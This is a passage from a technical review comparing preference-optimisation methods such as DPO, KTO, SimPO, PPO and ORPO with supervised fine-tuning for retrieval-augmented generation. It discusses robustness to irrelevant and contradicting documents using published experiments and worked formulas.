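| SFT on the best output | 0.76 |
| KTO | 0.85 |
| DPO | 0.86 |

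KTO and DPO differed by only ten questions in 1,000, which is well within chance. SimPO barely improved on the untrained model. It gave about 120 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than DPO, a larger gap than the 97 between SFT and DPO.

The tie is less surprising than it looks, because KTO's labels came from the same pairs. The researchers simply marked chosen outputs as good and rejected ones as bad. At the start of training every output's gain is zero, and so is KTO's reference point, so every label has the same strength. If each output keeps one label for every pair it appears in, and good and bad labels have equal weight, KTO's first step is in the direction

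$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

DPO's first step has the same direction as KTO's, and the two methods diverge only as the model changes. So the experiment shows that KTO can use Ext2Gen's pairs about as well as DPO can, but not that unpaired labels are as good as pairs. Labels from users of a live system would be quite different, because most questions would have only one answer and easy questions would collect most of the good labels.

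### Did SimPO get a fair trial?

Ext2Gen trained all three methods with DPO's setup, including a learning rate of 0.000005. This is 5 to 17 times the rates Meng and colleagues used for SimPO, but they trained all of a model's parameters. Ext2Gen trained only a small added set, which usually calls for a higher rate, and its rate was ten times the usual one for DPO. Multiplying SimPO's usual rates by ten gives 0.000003 to 0.00001, so the rate was probably reasonable for SimPO. With the same adjustment, KTO's rate was about a tenth of the recommended one, but KTO still did well.

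The settings inside the loss are a bigger worry. In describing their training, Song and colleagues list the steps, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, but not $\beta$ or $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, whereas 0.1 is common for DPO. If "the same setup" included DPO's $\beta$, SimPO's loss would have barely differed between pairs the model had learned and pairs it had not.

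With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2.5$, SimPO gives a weight of 0.44 to a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 0.3 in average log-probability per token, and 0.78 to a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the same margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.62 and 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can fail without a similar weighting.

SimPO's lack of a reference model may also have mattered. SimPO relies partly on varied training data to limit drift, but Ext2Gen trains on one task in one format for 9,000 steps. However, the SimPO model was about as accurate as the untrained one, so there is no clear sign that it drifted into worse text.

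SimPO has worked on another task that uses documents. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to cite the sentences that support each statement in its answers. The model scored its own citations by how much less likely the statement became when the cited sentences were removed from the context, and how likely it stayed when only those sentences were kept. The method raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 5.3 points. This doesn't show that SimPO is better than DPO at citing, but it suggests that Ext2Gen's result reflects its settings more than a general failure of SimPO.

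### SimPO's lead on chat

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared the methods on general requests, using four starting models. They did the SFT for two of these themselves and then trained them on standard UltraFeedback pairs. The other two were released Instruct models, which they trained on the models' own answers.

| Starting model | Test | Before | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
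| | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 17.9 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO scored highest in all eight rows, beating DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the methods' scores were too close to separate them. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every method thoroughly, although the highest learning rate they tried may have been too low for KTO.

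SimPO's advantage came mainly from dividing by length. Without the division, the first Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 21.5 to 11.9, well below DPO's 15.1. Without the target margin, it dropped only to 16.8. The Instruct version scored 32.1 with full SimPO, 19.1 without the division and 30.9 without the margin.

DPO already corrects for part of the effect of length. A long answer has a low log-probability under both the trained model and the starting model, so much of that effect cancels when DPO compares them. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between answer length and average log-probability per token on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

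### Why averaging may not suit extracted evidence

An Ext2Gen output contains quoted sentences and an answer. The chosen outputs averaged 137 words and the rejected ones 150, apparently including the quotations. SimPO averages over all these words, so a single wrong date makes little difference to the score.

Suppose two outputs for the bridge question are identical except for the year. Training raises the probability of 1932 at that point from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of 1923 from 0.6 to 0.06. The table shows the result for a bare 10-token answer and for a 60-token output that begins with a quotation, with $\beta$ at 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SimPO.

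| | 10 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO margin | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SimPO difference in scores | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With a target margin of 1, SimPO's weight on the 60-token pair drops only from 0.74 to 0.71, although the model now almost always gives the right date. To reach the target, the preferred output's total log-probability would have to exceed the other's by 30. In a real pair, the outputs also differ in wording and in the sentences they quote, so much of that gap could come from those differences rather than the date.

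Outputs of different lengths cause another problem. When two outputs begin with the same quotation, DPO's effects on it cancel exactly. SimPO divides each output's effect by that output's length, so something is left over. Suppose both outputs quote the same 50 tokens from the harbour bridge chunk, then the chosen one gives a full 40-token answer and the rejected one a wrong 10-token answer. The net push on each quoted token is proportional to

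$$\frac{1}{90} - \frac{1}{60} \approx -0.006$$

so this pair makes the model less likely to quote the right sentence. The push is half as strong as the one that raises each token of the correct answer. If the chosen output is the shorter one, the push on the quotation is upwards instead. Rejected outputs in Ext2Gen were slightly longer on average, so the overall effect may have been harmless, but individual pairs could still have penalised good evidence.

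Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to match training more closely to generation. Xiao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that both DPO and SimPO still leave a gap, partly because their losses do not properly reflect how much the early tokens matter when a model writes. This could matter when the evidence comes before the answer, because a model that starts by quoting the railway bridge chunk is much more likely to end with 1923.

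### What an average hid about KTO

The FeedSum experiment used the same pairs and training setup for DPO and KTO. Song and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO trains the model on answers it writes during training, and limits how much each update can change the model.

| Further training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
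|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| PPO | 0.842 | 0.558 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| KTO | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

KTO's average score across three qualities was almost as high as DPO's. But about one in five sentences in its summaries was unfaithful to the document, compared with one in seven before training and one in fourteen after DPO. A gain of 0.338 in conciseness offset this loss in the average, which weights the three qualities equally. If faithfulness counted twice, DPO would score 0.784 and KTO 0.750. No choice of weights is neutral, so a developer who needs faithful answers should set a minimum for faithfulness before comparing averages.

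Song and colleagues suggest that methods with absolute labels tend to concentrate on the model's weakest quality, which here was conciseness, while pairwise comparisons balance the qualities better. The scores fit this explanation, but DPO also improved conciseness more than anything else. If the labels came straight from the pairs, as in Ext2Gen, DPO and KTO started in the same direction, so the difference between them must have developed during training.

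The way each method weights its examples could explain the difference in results. Suppose a good summary and a bad one are mostly the same, but the bad one adds a false sentence. Early training might raise the log-probability of both by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is still zero, so DPO keeps pushing the two apart at its starting strength. KTO scores each summary separately. If its reference point has stayed near zero, its push on both summaries has shrunk to less than a fifth of its peak, and the model may still generate the false sentence. Brevity is easier to learn because it separates good summaries from bad ones across many documents. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on FeedSum.

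Unfaithful summaries could also be labelled "chosen". A summary needed an average score of 80%, so one with 60% for faithfulness, 85% for completeness and 100% for conciseness would have qualified. Both methods would then have raised the probability of its false sentences. Requiring, say, 95% for faithfulness would exclude such summaries but leave less training data.

PPO made the model worse on all three qualities. Song and colleagues attribute this to its reward model, which they built from Llama 3 8B and which did not predict the detailed scores well. DPO instead used the 70-billion-parameter model's ratings directly. PPO also had a different training setup, so the result is stronger evidence about that reward model than about PPO. Song and colleagues also consider PPO poorly suited to long documents because it has to generate new summaries at every step.

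### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found a better result for both KTO and PPO. They applied SFT to the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023, then trained separate copies with PPO, DPO and KTO on about 20,000 examples of general instructions and safety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The judge agreed with human raters 77.6% of the time on factuality but only 63.2% on conciseness.

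The methods had similar factuality scores on data like their training data. On less familiar data, DPO and KTO scored highest and SFT scored lowest. One of these less familiar tests was summarising Reddit posts, where a classifier checked for unsupported claims. KTO was strongest when the model generated text with little randomness, as systems that answer from documents often do, while DPO was strongest with more randomness. KTO therefore does not always make a model less faithful, and the loss of faithfulness in FeedSum may depend on its labels, in which conciseness made up a third of the score.

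PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO was better than the other methods at combining conciseness with helpful refusals. PPO's poor result in FeedSum is therefore not typical. Janiak and colleagues did not test SimPO, and only a small share of their tests used documents, which limits what they can conclude about noisy contexts.

The choice of preference pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose a suitable strategy, such as asking a question or offering advice, at each turn of a supportive conversation. DPO, KTO, SimPO and two related methods all beat SFT. The researchers then kept DPO but replaced the low-scoring rejected replies with replies that used a randomly chosen strategy. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right strategy.

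| Model | SFT | DPO, random rejected replies | DPO, low-scoring rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 |

With random rejected replies, the Llama model lost most of its advantage over SFT and the Gemma model lost all of it, while the Qwen model lost little. A random strategy is sometimes a good one, so some of these pairs probably taught the models to avoid suitable replies. The equivalent mistake in RAG would be to mark an answer as rejected because it came from a weaker model, without checking it against the chunks.

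### Choosing a method for the data at hand

If a developer has several scored answers to each question, some right and some wrong, DPO is the natural choice. It had the best results in both Ext2Gen and FeedSum and has the fewest settings to tune.

KTO suits unpaired feedback, such as a log of single answers that users marked as helpful or unhelpful. Users tend to notice a long answer more readily than an unsupported one, so a developer should check logged answers against the chunks before using them as good examples. Neither Ext2Gen nor FeedSum gives a reason to split existing pairs into separately labelled answers for KTO.

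SimPO is worth trying when answers vary widely in length and do not begin with long quotations. It needs its own search over $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because reusing DPO's values could waste the whole run.

PPO doesn't need stored pairs, but it needs a reliable way to score new answers throughout training. For questions whose answer is a single known date, a program that checks the date might be enough. Explanations that draw on several chunks would need a judge that can also check faithfulness, and running a strong judge on every new answer would be expensive.

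A developer who can do only a few training runs would probably gain more from trying several learning rates with DPO than from running each method once. Ext2Gen's single SimPO run scored no better than SFT, and one run cannot show whether the method or its settings were the cause.

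## Does preference training make models more robust to irrelevant documents?

The railway bridge article can distract a model into answering 1923 for the harbour bridge. Unlike the documents in the next section, it doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training.

SFT can prepare a model for irrelevant articles by including them in the training prompts and keeping the correct date as the target. Preference training also trains the model against the wrong answer drawn from an irrelevant article, such as 1923. SFT trains the model to give the correct year only after the exact words that precede it in the reference answer, although the effect may carry over to other wordings. In preference training, the rejected answer can include the text that led to the mistake, such as a quotation from the railway article.

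### SFT with false documents in the prompt

In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) tried a simple form of the SFT approach. They collected 1,653 examples from sources such as legal documents, scientific papers and news. Each had a true passage, a false one that GPT-4o wrote to resemble it, a question, and an answer that GPT-4o wrote from the true passage alone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 steps of 64 examples, or about one pass through the data. On 165 test questions, the share of answers that GPT-4o rated accurate rose from 77.0% to 98.2%.

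The judge counted an answer as "accurate" if every detail in it came from the true passage, even if the answer was incomplete. Training the model to imitate GPT-4o's answers, which kept to the passage, might have raised this score even without false passages in the prompts, but Lee, Lin and Tan did not train a model that way for comparison. GPT-4o also wrote the false passages in the test, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of judging which passage to trust.

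Still, the result is very different from Ext2Gen's, where SFT on answers written from only the relevant chunks made the larger Llama less accurate. Overtraining of Ext2Gen's SFT model may explain the difference, since Finetune-RAG made only one pass through its data, but Finetune-RAG's prompts also contained far less noise.

### Rejecting the answers that noise produces

*RoseRAG* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied preference training to models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. To make a chosen answer, the researchers gave the model the question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and asked for an explanation of up to four sentences. The model then answered the question again using its explanation, and the researchers kept the explanation only if this answer was right. The rejected answers were the same model's ordinary attempts, made without the correct answer in the prompt,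 so no stronger model was needed. The paper describes no step for removing ordinary attempts that happened to be right, so some rejected answers may have been correct.

From several candidates, they chose the good answer that the model was least likely to write and rejected the ordinary answer that it was most likely to write. This directs training at mistakes the model really makes. But longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so the rule may also favour long chosen answers and short rejected ones.

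The loss was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a comparison to the SFT loss and needs no starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The probability of a whole answer is so small that it nearly equals its odds. The logarithm of the odds ratio is therefore close to the difference in log-probability between the two answers. For the bridge pair, this difference rises from -2 to 0 during training, and the comparison term (before multiplying by $\beta$) falls from 2.13 to 0.69. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the comparison term and leaves only the SFT loss.

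The SFT baseline below is InstructRAG, an earlier method that trains a model to imitate its own explanations. Both tests require combining facts from several passages. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly match the correct answer.

| Model | Test | No training | SFT (InstructRAG) | RoseRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | HotpotQA | 27.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 6.2 | 23.6 | 31.6 |
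| Llama 3.2 1B | HotpotQA | 27.8 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 16.0 | 23.8 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HotpotQA | 36.4 | 38.0 | 42.4 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15.2 | 29.0 | 37.2 |

RoseRAG also beat the SFT baseline with all three models on a third test, which used yes-or-no questions. The two tests in the table had 500 questions each, so a lead of about four points on one of them could be due to chance, but RoseRAG is unlikely to have won all nine comparisons by chance.

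The lead depended on the rule for selecting preference pairs. Without the rule, Qwen scored 30.6 on HotpotQA, slightly below the SFT baseline. Applying it only to the chosen answers raised the score to 33.2, applying it only to the rejected answers raised it to 33.0, and applying it to both raised it to 34.8. Reversing the rule for both gave 26.6, which is worse than no training.

Selecting the chosen answers also changes what the SFT term imitates, so part of the gain may come from better references. Not all of it does, because Liu, Jiang and colleagues got better results with $\beta$ between 0 and 0.5 than with $\beta = 0$, though scores fell again above 0.5. Three other preference losses with an SFT term, including the one from Pang and colleagues, did about as well as ORPO.

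In a more direct test of robustness, the researchers varied the number of retrieved passages from one to ten. The untrained Qwen model's accuracy declined after two passages, while the RoseRAG model's rose until five and then stayed level. They did not run the SFT baseline in this test, so SFT might have had a similar effect.

### Learning to use documents before learning to ignore them

*PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B with SFT, then with three stages of DPO. The SFT stage used about 59,000 answers that ChatGPT wrote from relevant passages, with the correct short answers as hints.

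- The first trained the model to give complete answers. Its prompts contained only relevant passages. The rejected answers came from the model when some of those passages were missing, and each left out part of the correct answer.
- The second added four irrelevant passages to the prompt, two on the question's subject and two from searches for other questions. ChatGPT's answer, written without the noise, was the chosen one. The model's own answer to the noisy prompt was the rejected one if it was incomplete.
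- The third trained the model to cite the right passages.

The table shows the percentage of correct short answers that the models included, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training so far | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 35.4 | 47.8 |
| SFT | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Then DPO for completeness | 55.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| Then DPO with noise | 57.4 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
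| Then DPO for citations | 57.6 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

The noise stage added 1.6 to 2.0 points, compared with 3.8 to 5.0 for the completeness stage. Most of DPO's benefit therefore came from pairs without irrelevant passages.

The measure does not penalise extra claims, so it favours models that write more. In one example, the question was who played Ingrid in the television series *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*. Before preference training, the 13-billion-parameter model named Erika Flores, who played a different character. Afterwards, it correctly named both actresses who played Ingrid but added an unnecessary sentence about Flores.

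The order of the stages mattered. When the noise stage came directly after SFT, the average for Llama 2 7B dropped from 51.0 to 37.0. Mixing the noise pairs with the completeness pairs gave an average of 44.7. Wu and colleagues think a model that has not yet learned to use relevant passages responds to the noise pairs by ignoring passages in general.

However, the damage varied widely between datasets. The score fell only from 54.6 to 52.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions that supplied 90% of the noise pairs, but it fell from 68.5 to 37.5 on TriviaQA, which supplied none. The model may have learned something specific to the training pairs, such as the difference between ChatGPT's style and its own. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they paired GPT-4's correct answers with a model's own wrong ones.

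### When SFT on noisy prompts backfires

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with SFT on the chosen answers from the first two DPO stages. This is a fairly close comparison because the prompts and good answers were the same. Training on the completeness answers raised the SFT model's average from 51.0 to 51.6, but training on the answers to noisy prompts then lowered it to 44.7. Training with DPO on the same data gave an average of 57.4.

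They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. It is surprising that adding irrelevant passages to the prompts did so much harm, since Finetune-RAG did something similar and its model improved. An unsuitable learning rate could explain the drop, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence of how far well-tuned SFT falls behind DPO.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in newer models. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on prompts with random documents, unrelated conversations or hard distractors, which are texts written by a language model to resemble useful information. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Like preference optimisation, this compares good and bad answers, but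 the model generates them during training. One version of the reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on three document-based tests with hard distractors.

| Further training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 48.3 |
| SFT | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with evidence reward | 29.7 | 53.2 |

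SFT also harmed abilities other than the models' handling of documents. On a maths competition with hard distractors in the prompt, the larger model's score fell from 55.3 to 30.6 after SFT. The cause may have been that the training answers, which came from an Nvidia dataset, were too unlike the Qwen models' own reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem by training on the model's own answers, so its lead over SFT may have little to do with noise in the prompt. The researchers did not test DPO.

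Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning has a structural limit. In a language model, the score $x_i^\top W x_j$ determines how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors and $W$ is a matrix of parameters. The model converts these scores into weights that add up to one. Fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, which adds $x_i^\top \Delta W x_j$ to each score.

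The model can ignore the railway chunk only if this addition is much lower for the railway chunk's tokens than for the harbour chunk's. But the additions must be almost equal across the harbour chunk's tokens to preserve the existing balance among them. Liu, Lin and Liu prove that keeping the relevant weights within a fraction $\epsilon$ of their ideal values requires these additions to differ by no more than about $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$, which is 0.05 for a tolerance of 5%. To make a distracting token's weight 100 times smaller relative to the relevant ones, the same linear change must also lower that token's score by 4.6 relative to theirs.

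Their remedy is to pass the addition through a function that is steep near zero and then flattens:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} \max(\xi \tanh z,\; z) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \min(\xi \tanh z,\; z) & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\xi = 5$, additions of 2 and 3 for two relevant tokens become 4.8 and 5.0, while an addition of -2 for a distracting token becomes -4.8. This brings the relevant tokens' values closer together and moves the distracting token's value further from them.

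The limit seems to have little effect in practice. Liu, Lin and Liu tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts containing the relevant passages and three distracting ones. Its average accuracy over five sets of questions was 50.2% without training, 72.0% after ordinary SFT and 74.2% with their function. Ordinary SFT therefore accounted for about 90% of the improvement. The argument is also no reason to prefer DPO, since DPO changes the same matrices.

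Putting the question before the documents also reduced the effect of noise, without any training. A model processes text in order, so it cannot interpret a passage in light of a question that comes later. On Natural Questions, the change in order raised accuracy from 46.7% to 52.4% for the untrained Llama and from 56.3% to 61.2% for GPT-4o.

### Simple and complex SFT in stronger models

*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether elaborate training against noise is still worthwhile. It compares eight kinds of SFT but no preference methods. Six differ in which passages go into the training prompts. The other two, RAAT and IRM, add a term to the loss that penalises a model for doing much better with some documents than with others. For IRM, this term is proportional to the variance of the loss across types of document. The table gives the percentage of exact matches,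 averaged over four sets of questions.

| SFT method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage with the answer, or drop the question | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Passage with the answer, or the top result | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Result from another question's search | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixture of high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages | 40.7 | 47.8 |
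| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 |

IRM scored 5.6 points higher than random search results with Llama 2 but 1.4 points lower with Llama 3. This is good evidence that the more complex loss had stopped helping. Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models' confidence is already a better indicator of whether their answers are right. Before training, Llama 2 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers to HotpotQA than in its right ones, while Llama 3 was clearly less confident in its wrong answers.

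The paper's headline figures overstate how much the gap between the worst and best methods on Natural Questions shrank. It reports a fall from 21.87% to 7.90%, but these are relative differences, and they leave out the method in the table's first row. In percentage points, the gap fell from 6.4 to 3.3. With that method included, it fell only from 10.7 to 9.2.

A larger set of models does not show a steady decline either. The table below gives the gap in points between the best and worst of four passage-selection methods on Natural Questions for Qwen2.5.

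| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the narrowing happened between the two smallest models. For Llama 3, the gap was 3.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 at 70 billion.

The "random" passages came from the top 20 results for the same question, so many would have been on the right subject and some would have contained the answer. Training on passages retrieved for a different question gave worse results with both Llama models. Ordinary search results probably work well for training because they resemble what the model will receive in use. Training only on helpful passages gives a model little practice at recognising useless ones. When each training prompt had three passages, three random results beat three passages that contained the answer, by 1.8 points for Llama 2 and 1.5 for Llama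 3.

### Does the advantage of comparisons shrink?

Stronger models still have much room to improve at handling irrelevant documents, at least when those documents are written to mislead. Lee, Jo and colleagues tested several models without further training. The scores below are averages over the same three document-based tests as before.

| Model | No added noise | Random document | Hard distractor |
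|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, lost two points when given random documents but 34 when given hard distractors. Across all 11 of the researchers' tests, which also covered reasoning and tool use, its average score fell by 9.0% with random documents and 38.3% with hard distractors. When the distractor was more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning but were less accurate. Real documents may be much less harmful. In tests by Luo and colleagues, four documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's score by about six points.

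Nobody appears to have compared DPO with well-tuned SFT on noisy prompts across a wide range of model strengths. In PA-RAG, the three DPO stages together added 6.6 points to SFT for Llama 2 7B, 6.7 for Llama 2 13B and 6.5 for Llama 3 8B. These results show no sign that the gain declines as models get stronger, but the three models were almost equally accurate after SFT, so they hardly differed in strength. RoseRAG's lead over SFT was about as large for Gemma, its most accurate model, as for the other two, but all three models were very small.

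Lakara and colleagues found that DPO's lead disappeared in larger models, but this was on summaries where the untrained models already scored close to perfect. Hard distractors leave more room for improvement. On the document-based tests with hard distractors, reinforcement learning added about one point for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and three for the 30-billion-parameter one. With random documents instead, it lowered the smaller model's score by about five points and raised the larger one's by about three. These results cover only two models and a different training method, but they give no reason to assume that comparisons stop helping as models improve.

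## Documents that contradict the model, and questions they cannot answer

Suppose again that the model has memorised 1930 as the harbour bridge's date, but the retrieved chunk gives 1932. The model's most likely mistake is to answer 1930, and a developer can find this out by asking the question without any documents. If the search had missed the 1932 chunk, the right output would be "No answer", and the likely mistake would be to give a date anyway. The developer can use either predictable mistake as the rejected answer in a preference pair without using a judge.

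Such a pair also isolates the choice between the document and the model's memory, because the opening words that both answers share cancel out in the DPO loss. But answers this similar raise the risk of likelihood displacement.

The greater danger is that the document may be wrong. If it contains a misprinted date, a model trained always to follow the text will repeat that date, even if it would have given the correct one without the document. A law firm that supplies its own contracts may accept this, but a system that searches the open web needs a model that can sometimes reject what a page says.

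### Training on deliberately false text

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a test called ConFiQA from facts about well-known people, places and works. GPT-4 described each subject in about 100 words, including a true fact, and a program then replaced that fact with a false one. In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American citizen, and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić leads the United States. The model must then name the head of state of Moore's country. It should answer Komšić if it follows the text and Charles III if it relies on memory.

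In the training pairs, the chosen answer was based on the false facts and the rejected answer on the true ones. The SFT models were trained only on the chosen answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text on questions about a single fact. The reworded prompt presents the text as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion.

| Model | No training | Reworded prompt only | SFT | DPO |
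|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The results were similar on altered passages from Natural Questions. Averaged over the four models, 55% of answers followed the text without training, 56% after SFT, 84% with the reworded prompt and 94% after DPO.

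Bi and colleagues conclude that models trained with SFT fail to generalise the goal of following the text. A simpler explanation is that their SFT run was too weak. It changed the scores by less than two points in every row of the table, whereas Finetune-RAG changed a model's behaviour considerably in 20 steps of SFT. Bi and colleagues do not report their SFT settings, so their comparison is poor evidence against SFT.

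The false passages were also crude. In one about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the program changed "Set in the streets of Mumbai" to "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because "IN" is an abbreviation for India. Such errors may be a good reason for a model not to follow a passage. GPT-4o followed the text in only 12.1% of its answers, far less often than Llama 2 7B, and may have been better at detecting such errors.

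The measured gain from Context-DPO also depends on how answers are scored. Bi and colleagues gave no credit to an answer that mentioned the true fact alongside the text's version, and found a gain of 34 points. *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accepted any answer that contained the text's version, and by that measure Llama 3 8B rose from 81.9% before training to 89.6% after it, a gain of about 8 points.

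To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues tested the DPO models on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, without giving them documents. No score fell by more than 2.2 points, so the training left the models' knowledge largely intact. The test doesn't show whether the models would still use that knowledge when a document is false. The training discourages this, because every chosen answer in the training data repeats a falsehood.

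### Pairs from the model's own answers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, trained a model without using false passages. They took about 900 questions with documents from MS MARCO and had the model answer each one with and without the documents. They treated the answer with documents as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one. After discarding outputs such as "I don't know", they had about 800 pairs, which they used for DPO. No person or stronger model labelled the pairs, and training on 400 to 500 of them gave about 85% of the total gain.

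The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO's ideal model fits this setup well, because the two answers are independent samples. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the documents, it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid q, c) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid q, c)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid q, c)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid q)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer's probability rises if the documents made it more likely and falls if they made it less likely. The table shows this for the bridge question with $\beta = 1$.

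| Answer | Without documents | With documents | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1930 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

SFT on the chosen answers would ideally leave the probabilities at 0.50 and 0.40, because the model already writes those answers from the same prompt. SSFO's gains are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from rejected answers, even though Tang, Wang and colleagues did not run SFT on the same data. But the formula does not depend on whether an answer is true, so if the chunk gave 1392 by mistake, the ideal model would favour 1392 in the same way.

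During training, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Tang, Wang and colleagues consider this a benign form of likelihood displacement, because the chosen answers still contain some memorised material and the lost probability moves to words from the documents. They tested this on MemoTrap, a set of prompts that require unusual endings to well-known sayings. In one prompt, the model must end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" instead of "yourself". After training, the requested words generally became more likely and the memorised ones less likely.

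They then strengthened the effect by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a factor $\lambda$ of 1.3 to 1.5. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 improved accuracy on MemoTrap from 76.2% to 78.3%. This could do harm because the effects of the chosen and rejected terms no longer cancel on words that both answers share. With $\lambda = 1.5$, each step lowers the probability of a shared opening such as "The bridge opened in" half as strongly as the chosen answer's term alone would raise it. The short training run may have prevented visible harm.

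SSFO also provides rare evidence from a large model. NQ-Swap consists of Natural Questions passages in which another name replaces the correct answer, and the score is the percentage of outputs that contain the new name.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
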